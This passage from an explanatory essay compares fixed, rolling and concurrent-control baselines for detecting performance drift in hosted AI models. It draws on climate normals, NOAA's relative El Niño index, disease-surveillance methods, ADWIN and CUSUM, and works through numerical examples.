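The formula's steps can be days instead of years. Suppose a model's daily score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points and falls by 0.075 points a day, so that β is again 0.05. A thirty-day average is 14.5 days out of date and therefore about 1.1 points too high. A ten-day average is noisier but only about 0.3 points too high. The typical error from lag and noise together is 1.1 points for the thirty-day average and 0.6 for the ten-day average.

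For a model that loses only one point a month, the best window is about 16 days. Its typical error is 0.45 points, compared with 0.56 for a 30-day window, so the choice hardly matters. Choosing is also difficult because the monitor has to estimate β first. A slope estimated from thirty daily scores has a standard error of about 0.021 in the same units as β, which is too imprecise to distinguish a β of 0.05 from one of 0.02 with any confidence.

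A recent baseline is better for predicting tomorrow's score, but an older one is better for showing that a model has declined. The delay error that Livezey and colleagues want to keep small, β[(N − 1)/2 + τ], is also the expected size of today's anomaly. For the model losing 0.075 points a day, today's score will on average be 0.3 points below a ten-day baseline that ends today, a gap too small to notice against daily noise of 1.5 points. It will on average be 7.8 points below a ten-day baseline that ended 100 days ago.

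### Optimal normals, trend lines and the hinge

An optimal climate normal is an average over the most recent N years, with N chosen to suit the record. Since the 1950s, researchers had looked for the window that best predicted the following year. The US Climate Prediction Center chose ten years for temperature and fifteen for precipitation. Livezey and colleagues objected to using one length everywhere, because the best length depends on the trend, which varies by place and season. They also found that when the trend is strong, no average stays accurate for long. With a trend of β = 0.10, the best window for estimating the climate ten years ahead is three years, and its error is still 1.54.

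A fitted straight line addresses the delay directly because its end point estimates the present, but estimating the slope adds uncertainty. For thirty years of independent noise, the error at the end of the line is about 0.13 regardless of the trend, so the line does better than the best average once β exceeds roughly 0.04. A few unusual years near the start can also tilt the line. The winters of 1976/77 and 1977/78 brought record cold to the eastern United States and unusual warmth to the west, so lines that begin with those winters overestimate warming in the east and underestimate it in the west.

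The hinge fit, which is flat from 1940 to 1975 and slopes afterwards, reduces this problem. The 35 flat years fix the level from which the slope starts, so two odd winters have less influence. Livezey and colleagues calculated that, with independent noise, a hinge stays within their error limit for 14 years beyond the data, compared with seven for a thirty-year line and three for the optimal average when β = 0.05. The Climate Prediction Center began using the hinge after a forecast for the winter of 1997/98 proved too cold in the west, an error the Center traced to ignoring the warming.

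These results depend on the trend being roughly linear after 1975. In desert California and the Sierra Nevada, late-winter temperatures rose and then seemed to level off, so the hinge gave a higher estimate for 2005 than the recent average did. Livezey and colleagues thought that noise might explain the difference. The assumption is riskier for hosted AI models because providers often change them in steps. A line fitted through a sudden drop will predict a further decline that may not happen. A flat level before the step and another after it would fit better, if the date of the step is known. Climatologists had outside evidence for starting the trend in 1975, and a provider's release notes could similarly help date a step.

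Weather services in Europe have chosen a more flexible curve. Scherrer, de Valk and colleagues (2022) compared several methods in *Estimating the current climate mean state at regional to local scales* and judged LOESS the most promising. LOESS fits a separate small regression around each point, giving nearby observations the most weight. The Dutch service already used it, and MeteoSwiss planned to adopt it. MeteoSwiss now estimates the current climate from the end of its trend line, where the uncertainty is largest.

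Subtracting such a line from the data, called detrending, leaves the short-term departures. Livezey (2014), in *Tracking Climate Change*, considered a running fifteen-year average inadequate for this because it still contains much of the natural variability the researcher wants to study and requires invented data at both ends of the record. A short rolling average would cause the same problems for a monitor that looks for unusual weeks around a model's slow decline.

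### How the alternatives performed

NOAA, the US climate agency, showed how much the choice of baseline matters in practice when it published three alternatives for 9,168 weather stations. *Alternative Normals, Version 1.0*, by Arguez and Vose, compares a rolling thirty-year average, an optimal normal and a hinge fit, all ending in 2008, with the averages for 1971–2000. The alternatives gave January minimum temperatures up to 4°C higher along much of the Canadian border. The hinge fit generally differed most from the old averages, and the rolling thirty-year average differed least. A plain average ignores the order of the years, so a cool first half of the window offsets a warm second half.

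A larger difference does not prove the hinge is more accurate. Wilks and Livezey (2013), in *Performance of Alternative "Normals" for Tracking Climate Changes*, tested eleven alternatives to the rolling thirty-year average by using them to project US temperatures for 2006–2012. The most recent fifteen-year average was the best single method overall, although hinges did well in spring and summer. A hybrid, which used a hinge where the trend was strong enough and the fifteen-year average elsewhere, balanced squared error and bias well.

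The simplest method therefore did better than the 2007 theory suggested, at least over those seven years. Data quality affected the result. Livezey later reported that the fifteen-year average won overwhelmingly on regional series with uncorrected jumps and trends from non-climatic causes. On corrected station data, it and the hinge each came first in 5 of 12 combinations of region and season. The hinge is probably more exposed to old station moves because it uses records back to 1940. The fifteen-year average had a larger bias, generally towards cold, as the delay term predicts for a warming climate.

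Proietti and Giovannelli (2025), in *On the Estimation of Climate Normals and Anomalies*, let each record determine how much correction it needs. They prove that an equally weighted average is the best least-squares estimate when the underlying level and seasonal cycle are constant. With a linear trend, recent years should count for more. Correcting the weights fully removes the bias but increases the variance, so they apply only part of the correction:

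weights = equal weights + λ × trend correction

λ ranges from 0 (a plain average) to 1 (the full correction). For each series, λ and a window of 6 to 30 years are chosen together to minimise the estimated squared error.

For 120 series of sea temperature in the region used to track El Niño, the best settings averaged λ = 0.10 and a window of about 29 years, close to the official method. The results were very different for 228 series of Pacific winds, where the plain thirty-year average was best for only three. A model's refusal rate and its coding score will probably need different windows too.

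Proietti and Giovannelli also tested the anomalies for stationarity. The test rejected stationarity for 55.3% of the wind series with the official method and for 3.5% with theirs. Stationary anomalies help forecasters, who want to study year-to-year swings without an underlying trend. They are weaker evidence that the new normals are accurate, because a baseline that follows any data closely enough will leave stationary anomalies. Someone checking a model for drift may be looking for the trend that this method removes.

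### Separating brief extremes from long-term warming

A trend removed from the anomalies can still be reported separately. In *Marine heatwaves need clear definitions so coastal communities can adapt*, Amaya, Jacox and colleagues (2023) proposed measuring heatwaves against a moving baseline and reporting the trend as "long-term temperature trends". Together, the two make up the total heat exposure. They compare this with the height of the sea, which depends on both slow sea-level rise and short storm surges.

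Their main example is the Gulf of Maine, where a US government report that used a fixed baseline recorded heatwaves for more than 80% of 2021. These waters had been warming by more than 0.3°C per decade, and the figure did not show whether brief extremes had also become more common. A fisheries manager could misread it as one burst of heat after another, with short normal spells in between. The difference affects the right response, because fishers can stop work for a few weeks during a short heatwave, whereas steady warming may require new fishing grounds, permits and equipment.

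Marine animals also respond differently to slow warming and sudden shocks. Short-lived species such as squid and sardines may adapt to slow warming but not to a sudden shock. Some corals can recover from a short shock but not from long exposure. Amaya and colleagues accept that a fixed baseline suits species with a definite temperature limit. They worry that constant talk of extremes could make the public stop paying attention, though they offer no survey evidence for this.

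The same separation works for a model's scores. Suppose a model averaged 60% in its first month and 54% over the last thirty days, and scores 47% today. The total anomaly is −13 points, made up of a six-point decline and a seven-point drop below the recent level. A company might respond to a sudden drop by switching to a backup model for the day, and to a lasting decline by rewriting its prompts or changing supplier.

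The case for a moving baseline is strongest when the trend is large relative to short-term swings. Heatwaves on land are typically about 5°C warmer than usual, compared with 1 to 2°C at sea, so the same warming saturates a fixed baseline sooner in the ocean. Rosselló, Pascual and Combes (2023), in *Assessing marine heat waves in the Mediterranean Sea*, found such saturation in the Mediterranean and argued that only a moving baseline keeps heatwaves consistently rare. That is largely true by construction, since a threshold at the 90th percentile of recent temperatures rises as the sea warms. A moving baseline is therefore useful for picking out unusual days, but it does not measure how dangerous those days are.

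### Sliding windows and ADWIN

Machine-learning engineers developed similar tools for models that make predictions from a continuous stream of data. The engineers' main concern is concept drift, a change in the relationship between a model's inputs and the correct outputs, which can make an unchanged model less accurate. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) explains that many detectors compare a measure such as the error rate in two windows of data and raise an alarm when the difference passes a threshold.

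The older window can stay fixed or move. *Outlook Towards Deployable Continual Learning for Particle Accelerators* (2025) describes a version that compares a sliding window of new data with a fixed reference window, which amounts to a fixed baseline. If both windows slide, the baseline is rolling. Either way, the engineer has to choose the window lengths. Long windows can give more accurate estimates but may miss rapid changes, and short windows catch sudden changes but may miss gradual ones.

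Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, introduced an algorithm, ADWIN, that adjusts the length itself. It works as follows:

1. It adds each new observation to a window of past ones.
2. It considers ways of splitting the window into an older part, with n₀ observations, and a newer part, with n₁.
3. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance would explain, it drops observations from the old end. Otherwise it lets the window grow.

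For observations between 0 and 1, the basic version requires a difference of at least

√[ln(4n/δ) / (2m)]

where n = n₀ + n₁, 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁, and δ controls the rate of false alarms. A smaller δ makes the test stricter.

With thirty daily averages on each side and δ = 0.05, the formula requires a difference of 53 percentage points between the two parts. If the monitor instead enters each of 1,000 daily task results as a separate 0 or 1, the required difference falls to 2.3 points, assuming the results are independent. ADWIN therefore suits large streams of individual results much better than a short series of daily scores.

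ADWIN's window grows as long as it detects no change, so it can detect a slow decline that a thirty-day baseline would absorb. For a model that loses one point a month on 1,000 tasks a day, the difference between the older and newer halves of the window reaches the threshold after about three and a half months, ignoring noise. The algorithm then discards the oldest results, so its window no longer shows how the model performed at release. The monitor therefore needs to record each cut and the performance levels before and after it.

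### When drift enters the baseline

The main objection to a rolling baseline is that it gradually absorbs the drift the monitor is meant to find. Disease surveillance has the same problem on a scale of days. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention developed the Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS), which compares each day's count of patients with certain symptoms to recent counts. Its C1 method uses the preceding seven days as the baseline and raises an alarm when a count is more than three standard deviations above their average.

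Suppose a hospital saw 4, 5, 6, 6, 6, 7 and 8 cases over the last seven days. The average is 6 and the standard deviation is about 1.3, so an alarm threshold three standard deviations above the average is about 9.9. Twelve cases today will raise an alarm. Tomorrow, the 12 replaces the 4 in the baseline, which raises the average to 7.1 and the standard deviation to 2.3. The threshold is now about 14.2, so another 12 cases won't raise an alarm, even though the outbreak continues.

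The C2 method leaves a gap between the baseline and the day under test. In *Initial Evaluation of the Early Aberration Reporting System*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues describe a version with a three-day gap, so the first day of an outbreak cannot affect the threshold on the second or third. They left C1 out of their simulations because they considered C2 clearly better at detecting an outbreak after its first day. Of the methods they tested, C2 was the least affected by correlation between one day's count and the next.

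A gap helps less with changes that build up slowly. Zhu and colleagues simulated outbreaks that tripled the rate of illness, either at once or over four days. At a false alarm rate of about 2%, a simple chart that compared only the current day with the baseline detected around 60% of the sudden outbreaks on their first day and fewer than 5% of the slow ones. Part of this difference arises because a slow outbreak adds fewer cases on its first day. A model's gradual decline is similarly hard to detect, because no single day differs much from the days before it.

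The length of the baseline also affects detection. In *Choice of Baseline Period for Limited Baseline Aberration Detection Methods*, Gangnon and Bellazzini (2022) set out to vary both the baseline's length, from 7 to 28 days, and its end point, from 1 to 7 days before the day under test. *Performance Characteristics Of Control Chart Detection Methods* (2022) reports a separate test on counts from US Department of Defense facilities, in which C2 detected 49.2% of artificial one-day outbreaks with a seven-day baseline, 55.3% with fourteen days and 57.1% with twenty-eight. Most of the improvement came from the first extra week. Seven readings give a poor estimate of normal variation, so a monitor of daily model scores should probably also use a baseline of at least two weeks.

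Livezey and colleagues' delay term shows how much a gap can add to the expected anomaly when drift is slow. For a model that loses one point a month, a seven-day baseline that ended yesterday gives an expected anomaly of 0.13 points. A three-day gap raises this to 0.23, still far too small to notice against daily noise of 1.5 points. With a thirty-day baseline and a ninety-day gap, the expected anomaly is 3.5 points. A gap that long reveals the decline, but the baseline is then a poor estimate of the model's present level.

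Another remedy is to add up small deviations, so that many slightly bad days together can raise an alarm. *Comparing syndromic surveillance detection methods* tested a cumulative sum of the differences between daily counts and a statistical model's predictions. This method performed significantly better than C1, C2 and C3 (a related EARS method) in every scenario, including those with strong seasonal cycles. The advantage may not carry over to slow drift in an AI model if the monitor keeps refitting the predictions to recent scores, because the predictions will then follow the decline and the deviations will stay small.

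## The case for comparing with a control at the same moment

Fixed and rolling baselines both come from the model's own past, so neither can separate a change in the model from a change in everything around it. Comparing the model with a concurrent control, such as an older version answering the same prompts at the same moment, sometimes can. In February 2026, NOAA made a similar change to its El Niño index, one of the most widely used measures in climatology.

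El Niño is a warming of the central and eastern equatorial Pacific that returns every two to seven years, and La Niña is the corresponding cooling. Together with the accompanying changes in wind and rainfall, they form the El Niño–Southern Oscillation (ENSO). Governments and aid agencies follow the ENSO index to prepare for droughts and floods.

### The old index and its moving reference

NOAA's Oceanic Niño Index (ONI) is the three-month average of the sea temperature anomaly in the Niño-3.4 region of the Pacific (5°N–5°S, 120°W–170°W). NOAA defines an El Niño episode as five consecutive overlapping three-month periods with the index above +0.5°C, and a La Niña episode as five with it below −0.5°C.

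The region had warmed since 1950, so a single fixed base period would have mixed the trend with the oscillation. The Climate Prediction Center's *Description of Changes to ONI* explains that the agency instead gave each five-year block of the record its own thirty-year base period, centred on that block. Values for 2001–2005, for example, are anomalies from the average of 1986–2015. A period centred on recent years would extend into the future, so for those years the Center used the latest thirty years available and revised the values every five years.

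These revisions could change the class of a past winter. In January 2026 the latest base period moved from 1991–2020 to 1996–2025. The new average for the Niño-3.4 region was cooler, as Gujarat Weather's *A Historical El Niño (2019-2020) Created by a Climatology Update* (2026) points out, so anomalies rose and the winter of 2019–20 changed from neutral to a weak El Niño. NOAA's forecasters had considered declaring an El Niño that winter and decided against it because winds and rainfall did not match the warm water, according to the agency's blog post *Is ENSO running a fever, or is it global warming?*

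The reference also lagged behind the warming. WMO's *Understanding ENSO Indices in a Warming Climate* (2026) puts tropical warming at about 0.11°C per decade. At that rate, a thirty-year average is already 0.16°C too cool when the period ends, almost a third of the 0.5°C threshold. The error makes El Niños look stronger and La Niñas weaker. Without adjustment, the warming could eventually make the index show a near-permanent El Niño, another case of saturation.

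### Subtracting the rest of the tropics

Van Oldenborgh, Hendon and colleagues, in *Defining El Niño indices in a warming climate* (2021), proposed comparing the Niño-3.4 region with the whole of the tropics at the same time. L'Heureux, Tippett and colleagues (2024), in *A Relative Sea Surface Temperature Index for Classifying ENSO Events*, simplified the calculation. Timofeyeva (2026), in *Public Information Statement 26-05*, announced that NOAA would use the result, the Relative Oceanic Niño Index (RONI), as its official measure from 1 February. The formula is

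RONI = (ONI − T) × σ(ONI) / σ(ONI − T)

T is the average anomaly of the tropical oceans between 20°S and 20°N, and σ is a standard deviation, which NOAA calculates separately for each time of year. Subtracting T makes the index less variable. The ratio restores the original variability, so forecasters can keep the ±0.5°C thresholds.

Suppose the Niño-3.4 region is 0.4°C below its average, the tropics are 0.4°C above theirs, and the ratio is 1.2. The old index is −0.4, which is neutral. The relative index is (−0.4 − 0.4) × 1.2 = −0.96, which is well within the La Niña range.

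The subtraction has a physical basis. Temperatures in the upper tropical atmosphere vary little from place to place and depend largely on the average surface temperature of the whole tropics. Air therefore rises, and rain falls, where the sea is warm compared with the rest of the tropics. L'Heureux and colleagues prefer the subtraction to detrending because nobody can be sure that a fitted trend will continue into the present.

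The relative index still uses a base period, but the choice matters much less. If N is the temperature of the Niño-3.4 region, M is the mean temperature of the tropics, and the subscript b marks their averages over the base period, the part of the formula in brackets is

(N − N_b) − (M − M_b)

If a newer base period raises N_b and M_b by the same amount, the two increases cancel. L'Heureux and colleagues tested this by classifying every El Niño and La Niña since 1950 against different thirty-year periods, from 1931–1960 to 1991–2020. With the old index, an older base period produced more and longer El Niños, and a newer one produced more and longer La Niñas. With the relative index, the classifications were much more consistent in all three temperature datasets they used.

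### How the record changed

The El Niño of 2023–24 reached +2.1°C on the old index and +1.5°C on the new one, according to the National Weather Service's *Relative Oceanic Niño Index (RONI)* (2026). WMO reports that the change of index moved it from the top five El Niños to tenth. The National Weather Service attributes the 0.6°C difference to general trends in the oceans, but the long-term trend looks too small to explain it. At 0.11°C per decade, the tropics would have warmed by only about 0.2°C between the middle of the base period and 2023. The Atlantic and Indian Oceans were also extremely warm that year, according to Henson's *A new and better way to keep tabs on El Niño*. Comparing with a control at the same moment removes any warmth that the measured region and the control share, including temporary warmth that a trend line would leave in.

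The La Niña of 2016–17 shows the opposite error. It only just crossed NOAA's threshold, and Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, which uses −0.8°C, did not declare it at first. Borenstein (2017), in *Weak and short La Nina fades away; climate shifts to neutral*, reported that NOAA declared it over after four months and ranked it among the weakest and shortest on record. Yet the atmosphere and the regional effects resembled those of a moderate event. By June 2017, crop losses, livestock deaths and worsening food shortages had affected 26.5 million people in the Horn of Africa. In the relative values tabulated by Null (2026) in *El Niño and La Niña Years and Intensities*, this La Niña reaches −1.0°C and stays at −0.8°C or below for five overlapping periods.

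WMO argues that a clearer signal could have led to earlier action. This is plausible but hard to establish, since NOAA had declared a La Niña even with the old index. A temperature pattern in the Indian Ocean also contributed to the drought.

At first the change removed three weak El Niño winters and two weak La Niña winters from the record. It added the El Niño of 1992–93 and the La Niñas of 2024–25 and 2025–26. In August 2026 NOAA moved to a newer temperature dataset because its data centre was discontinuing the old one, according to the Climate Prediction Center's *ENSO* (2026). In Null's table, which uses the newer data, two of the three removed El Niños and one of the two removed La Niñas are back. The control made the record less sensitive to the base period, but it could not prevent changes caused by switching datasets.

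Strong El Niños remain strong on the new relative index. In November 2026, the Climate Prediction Center's *ENSO Diagnostic Discussion* (2026) gave the current El Niño about a 60% chance of exceeding every other since 1950. The relative index also matches rainfall better than the old one. L'Heureux and colleagues found that it explained 5 to 10 percentage points more of the variation in winter rainfall in parts of eastern Australia and the southern United States. However, forecasts of the relative index are slightly less accurate for the first half of the year, because subtracting the tropical average removes a part that is fairly predictable in those months.

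### Controls for a deployed model

Applying the argument about oceans to AI models relies on analogy, and the figures in the examples below are invented. A monitor could use at least three kinds of control.

One control is an older version of the model. In a shadow run, the operator sends a sample of users' prompts to both versions but shows users only the current version's replies. The same grader then scores both sets. If users start asking harder questions or the grader becomes stricter, both scores should fall. This works best for single questions. In a long conversation, the user's second message responds to the current version's first reply, so the older version has to continue from a reply it didn't write. With coding agents, the operator also needs a separate copy of the user's files for the older version to change.

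A holdback group is a set of users who keep the old version after an update. It can reveal effects that a grader cannot measure, such as whether people complain more or give up sooner. The operator should choose the group at random, because people who ask to keep an old version probably differ from those who accept the new one. Climatologists have no equivalent because they cannot assign part of the Pacific to a different climate. But small groups give noisy results. If 19,000 users receive the update and 1,000 do not, about 95% of the sampling variance in the comparison comes from the smaller group. A long holdback also denies those users any improvements.

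Outside testers usually can't access users' prompts or a holdback group, but they can query several companies' models on the same day with the same probe set. If one model's score falls while the others hold steady, the probe set and the grader are unlikely causes. If all the scores fall together, the tester should check the probe set and the grader first. When a model is compared with an average of several models, that average should exclude the model under study. If one of five models falls by ten points and the others hold steady, the average of all five falls by two, so the model appears to have fallen by only eight points relative to the average.

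The El Niño index has this fault, because the Niño-3.4 region is part of the tropics. The region covers only about 4% of the tropical band, but an El Niño also warms water far beyond it. Stockdale (2026), in *Measuring the strength of El Niño*, explains that the ratio in the formula compensates for this. The ratio is highest in March and April, when the warmth has spread across the tropics and the Niño-3.4 region is already cooling.

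### The difference of differences

Let Y be the score of the model under study and C the score of the control. The estimate is

D = (Y_after − Y_before) − (C_after − C_before)

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It compares each score only with its own earlier value, so the scores can have permanently different levels. It assumes that Y and C would have moved by the same amount without a change specific to the model.

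Suppose a company runs both versions on 1,000 live coding prompts in the first month and on another 1,000 in the sixth:

| | First month | Sixth month | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 70% | 61% | −9 points |
| Older version | 64% | 59% | −5 points |
| Difference | +6 points | +2 points | −4 points |

The current version's anomaly against a fixed baseline is −9 points. The older version lost five points over the same period, which suggests that the prompts became harder or the grading stricter. Subtracting that loss leaves D = −4 points for the current version. Comparing the two versions in the sixth month alone would miss this decline, because the current version is still two points ahead.

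The control adds its own noise. If all four scores came from separate samples of 1,000 prompts, the standard error of D would be about 3.0 points, compared with 2.1 for the current version's change alone, so a four-point drop could easily be due to chance. Using the same prompts for both versions reduces this noise, because the two versions tend to fail on the same prompts. If the correlation between their results is 0.6, the standard error of D falls to about 1.9 points. When both series are equally variable, subtracting a control reduces noise only if the correlation exceeds 0.5.

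Unlike a rolling baseline, a frozen control does not absorb slow drift. If the model loses one point a month and the older version stays the same, D is −12 after a year. This requires a fixed "before" period, so the method still needs a record of both versions from the start.

### When the control changes too

The assumption that both scores would have moved by the same amount can fail even if neither model changes. Suppose the current version passes 95% of its tasks and the control passes 60%. The tasks then become harder in a way that halves each model's odds of success. The scores fall to about 90% and 43%, so D is roughly +13 points, and the current version seems to have improved. D is zero if it is calculated in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. A monitor should probably check both scales when the two scores are far apart.

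An older model used as a control also becomes outdated. Suppose the control passes 64% of ordinary prompts but fails every prompt about events after its training data ends. If such prompts grow from 5% to 15% of traffic, its score falls by 6.4 points. A current version that knows about those events and has not changed will then seem to have gained 6.4 points relative to the control.

The tropics have a similar problem. Henson reports that the eastern tropical Pacific has cooled over recent decades while most oceans have warmed, so the relative index makes La Niña look even more dominant than the old index did. Stockdale would leave this effect in the index, because a lasting change in the pattern of sea temperatures would also change the winds and rainfall. L'Heureux and colleagues are more cautious and say the index will need to be re-examined if the trends diverge significantly. The equivalent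 divergence is harder to justify in a comparison between AI models, because when a control fails on account of outdated knowledge, the operator learns nothing about whether the current version has drifted.

Random changes in the control also affect the comparison. Warm water in the Atlantic or Indian Ocean can alter the relative index for reasons unrelated to El Niño, and Stockdale treats this as noise. An update to a rival company's model has the same effect when an outside tester uses that model as a control. Taking the median of several rival models instead of the average limits the influence of any one update.

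A more basic objection is that the shared change may be the one that matters. The medical assistant in the earlier example answers 100,000 questions a day. If patients begin to ask harder questions, dangerous errors may rise from 0.10% to 0.22% in both the current version and the control. D is then zero, although 120 more patients a day receive dangerous answers. The warming that NOAA subtracts also matters. Stockdale notes that warmer tropical seas increase evaporation and moisture transport, so the same relative El Niño can now have different effects than it did decades ago.

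Two versions from the same provider can also share a fault. If new serving software lowers both scores by six points, D is again zero. Providers retire old versions, sometimes before a slow decline is large enough to detect. The comparison then ends unless the monitor was already running a replacement alongside the old control.

An open-weight model on the monitor's own computer avoids both problems, because no provider can retire it or change its software. Its knowledge still becomes outdated, so it suits a stable probe set better than live traffic. Running it alongside the current and older hosted versions helps locate a fault. If all three answer the same probe set and both hosted versions' scores fall by six points while the open-weight model's score stays the same, the prompts and the grader are unlikely causes, and the most likely cause is the provider's serving software.

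## Which changes each baseline catches and which it misses

A concurrent control can help explain a change, but only after someone notices it, and whether they do depends heavily on the baseline. A worked example with invented figures shows where fixed, updated and rolling baselines give different results.

Suppose a monitor measures a model's error rate on a probe set every day. While nothing changes, the rate varies around 20% with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, independently from day to day. The alarm sounds when the rate is at least 3 points above the baseline. The fixed baseline is the average of the first 30 days, and day 1 is the day after that period ends. The rolling baseline is the average of the previous 30 days. The updated baseline is also a 30-day average, but the monitor recomputes it only every ten days.

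### Slow drift

From day 1, the expected error rate rises by 0.02 points a day. On day t it is 20 + 0.02t, so the expected anomaly against the fixed baseline is

a(t) = 0.02t

which reaches 3 points on day 150.

The rolling baseline on day t covers days t − 30 to t − 1, and the midpoint of that window is day t − 15.5. Once the whole window lies within the drift, from day 31, the expected anomaly is

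a(t) = 0.02t − 0.02(t − 15.5) = 0.02 × 15.5 = 0.31

The expected anomaly stays at 0.31 points for as long as the drift continues at that speed. It is smaller during the first month because the window still contains days from before the drift began. The 0.31 points are the delay error known from climate normals, which equals d(N + 1)/2 for a drift of d points a day and a window of N days ending yesterday. The expected anomaly would reach 3 points only if the drift were almost ten times as fast or the window were 299 days long.

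The updated baseline behaves almost the same way. On the day of an update it equals the rolling baseline, so the anomaly is 0.31. Over the next nine days the baseline stays fixed while the error rate rises by another 0.18 points, so the anomaly grows to 0.49. The next update brings it back to 0.31.

With the fixed baseline, noise can push a day's result past the threshold long before day 150, and the chance of this grows daily. The first alarm has about an even chance of coming by day 60, when the expected anomaly is only 1.2 points. With the rolling baseline, noise alone would set off the alarm about once in 630 days, and the drift raises this to about once in 245 days, which is still too rare for anyone to infer a steady decline.

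### A sudden jump

Now suppose that the error rate jumps by 4 points and stays there. The fixed baseline gives an expected anomaly of 4 points from then on. After k days, k of the 30 days in the rolling window come from after the jump, so the rolling baseline has risen by 4k/30. The expected anomaly is

a(k) = 4 − 4k/30 = 4(1 − k/30)

Seven days after the jump it is 3.07, and on the eighth day it falls to 2.93, below the threshold. With the updated baseline, the result depends on when the next update comes. The table covers the case where the jump happens on the day of an update, before the new readings can enter the baseline.

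| Days after the jump | Fixed | Updated every ten days | Rolling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 7 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.07 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.93 |
| 10 | 4.00 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| 20 | 4.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 30 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With other timings, the updated baseline keeps the expected anomaly above 3 points for between 8 and 17 days.

All three baselines will probably reveal the jump, since the chance of an alarm on the first day alone is about 84%. They differ in how long the jump stays visible. If the person who reads the alarms is away for a month, the rolling baseline will show nothing unusual when they return.

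A fixed baseline produced this kind of lasting signal at an online design platform. *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text* (Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor that compared each day's search queries with a baseline of 500,000 earlier ones. The difference rose in the fifth week and stayed high for the rest of the ten-week record. Most of it came from queries that were gibberish or not in English, and the cause was a change in how the platform processed them. With a rolling 30-day baseline, the signal would have faded within a month.

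### Weekly cycles, brief faults and recoveries

Many systems have a weekly cycle. Suppose the error rate in live traffic is 3 points higher at weekends than on weekdays. A 28-day baseline contains eight weekend days, so its average is 0.86 points above the weekday level. An ordinary Saturday is then 2.1 points above the baseline, and noise will cause a false alarm on about one weekend day in five. A 4-point jump on a Monday looks like one of 3.1 points, because the usual weekday level is below the baseline.

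This affects fixed, updated and rolling baselines alike. A 30-day window adds a small problem because it holds eight, nine or ten weekend days, depending on the day it starts. One remedy is a separate baseline for each day of the week, much as climatologists calculate separate normals for January and July. But a month has only four or five Saturdays, and the average of four has a standard error of 0.5 points. AWS's *RAIMON01-BP02 Set operational performance baselines and apply methods for drift detection* recommends collecting the baseline over a period that includes peak hours, quiet hours and seasonal variation. Covering a yearly cycle would take longer than many models stay in service.

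A brief fault can still distort a rolling baseline after the provider has fixed the fault. Suppose the error rate rises by 10 points for three days and then returns to normal. All three baselines reveal the fault immediately, but for the next four weeks the rolling window contains the three bad days, which raise its average by 1 point. A real 4-point jump during that time would appear as 3 points, and the chance of catching it on the first day would fall from 84% to about 50%.

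If the threshold also comes from the window, as in EARS, the three bad days raise it from 3 points to nearly 10. A fixed baseline avoids both problems unless the fault falls within its own 30 days.

Using the median instead of the average reduces the distortion from 1 point to about 0.13. The monitor could also leave out any day that set off an alarm. That works for a brief fault, but after a lasting jump most of the new days would also set off alarms and be left out, so the baseline would become almost fixed.

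The baselines also give different results when a model returns to its old behaviour. Suppose the 4-point jump lasts 60 days and the provider then reverses it. The fixed anomaly is 4 points for 60 days and zero afterwards. The rolling anomaly falls to zero within 30 days, drops to −4 on the day of the reversal, and takes another 30 days to return to zero. Someone who saw only the rolling anomaly might mistake the reversal for a new, suspicious change.

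A rolling baseline can miss a decline in performance and then detect the recovery. After 150 days of slow drift, the error rate is 3 points too high, but the rolling anomaly is still only 0.31 points. If an update restores the original rate overnight, the anomaly becomes −2.7 points, far larger in magnitude than any the drift produced.

### Detection delay and false alarms

Engineers judge a detector by its detection delay, the time between a change and the first alarm, and by how often it raises an alarm when nothing has changed. *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* (2025) describes how lowering the threshold shortens the delay but causes more false alarms.

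The definition of a false alarm can favour one baseline over another. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark* (2026) counts an alarm as a true detection if it comes within a set period after the drift begins. Further alarms in that period are repeats, and any alarm outside such a period is false. If the period is 30 days, the fixed baseline's alarm after the 4-point jump, which keeps sounding, would count as false from the second month on, even though the model is still worse. An alarm raised on day 60 of a slow drift would also count as false. A tester interested in lasting harm should count these alarms differently.

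False alarms accumulate because monitors check so often. If readings are independent and normally distributed, with a known mean and standard deviation, a reading falls more than three standard deviations from the mean with probability 0.0027, which gives one false alarm in about 370 checks on average. A monitor that checks one score a day has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A monitor that checks 189 endpoints every hour, like one in the first section, would get about 12 false alarms a day at the same threshold.

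*A Digital Pheromone-Based Approach for In-Control/Out-of-Control Classification* (2025) found the usual limits unworkable for this reason in a factory that produces 30 readings an hour. The limits would give a false alarm about every 12 hours and stop production far more often than the factory's existing rules did. Requiring two extreme readings in a row lengthens the average time between false alarms to about 229 days, if the readings are independent. It also delays detection by at least one reading. The delay matters little for daily scores but can matter a great deal for small shifts, because two extreme readings in a row are then rare.

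### Adding up small deviations

CUSUM is the usual name for the cumulative sum method that disease monitors use. For increases, its formula is

S(t) = max{0, S(t − 1) + x(t) − μ₀ − k}

Here x(t) is today's reading, μ₀ is the reference mean, and k is an allowance that stops ordinary noise from building up. The sum starts at zero and triggers an alarm when it reaches a threshold h. According to Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, the best k for detecting a given shift is half the size of that shift. The common choice of half a standard deviation therefore suits shifts of one standard deviation.

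Figures from JMP Community, a forum for users of the statistics program JMP, compare a three-sigma chart with a CUSUM that has k = 0.5 and h = 5, both in standard deviations:

| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Average readings before an alarm, three-sigma chart | Average readings before an alarm, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
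| 4 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

CUSUM has fewer false alarms and detects a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast. It is slightly slower to detect a shift of four standard deviations, because the sum takes time to build up. A monitor can run both charts, but this adds some false alarms.

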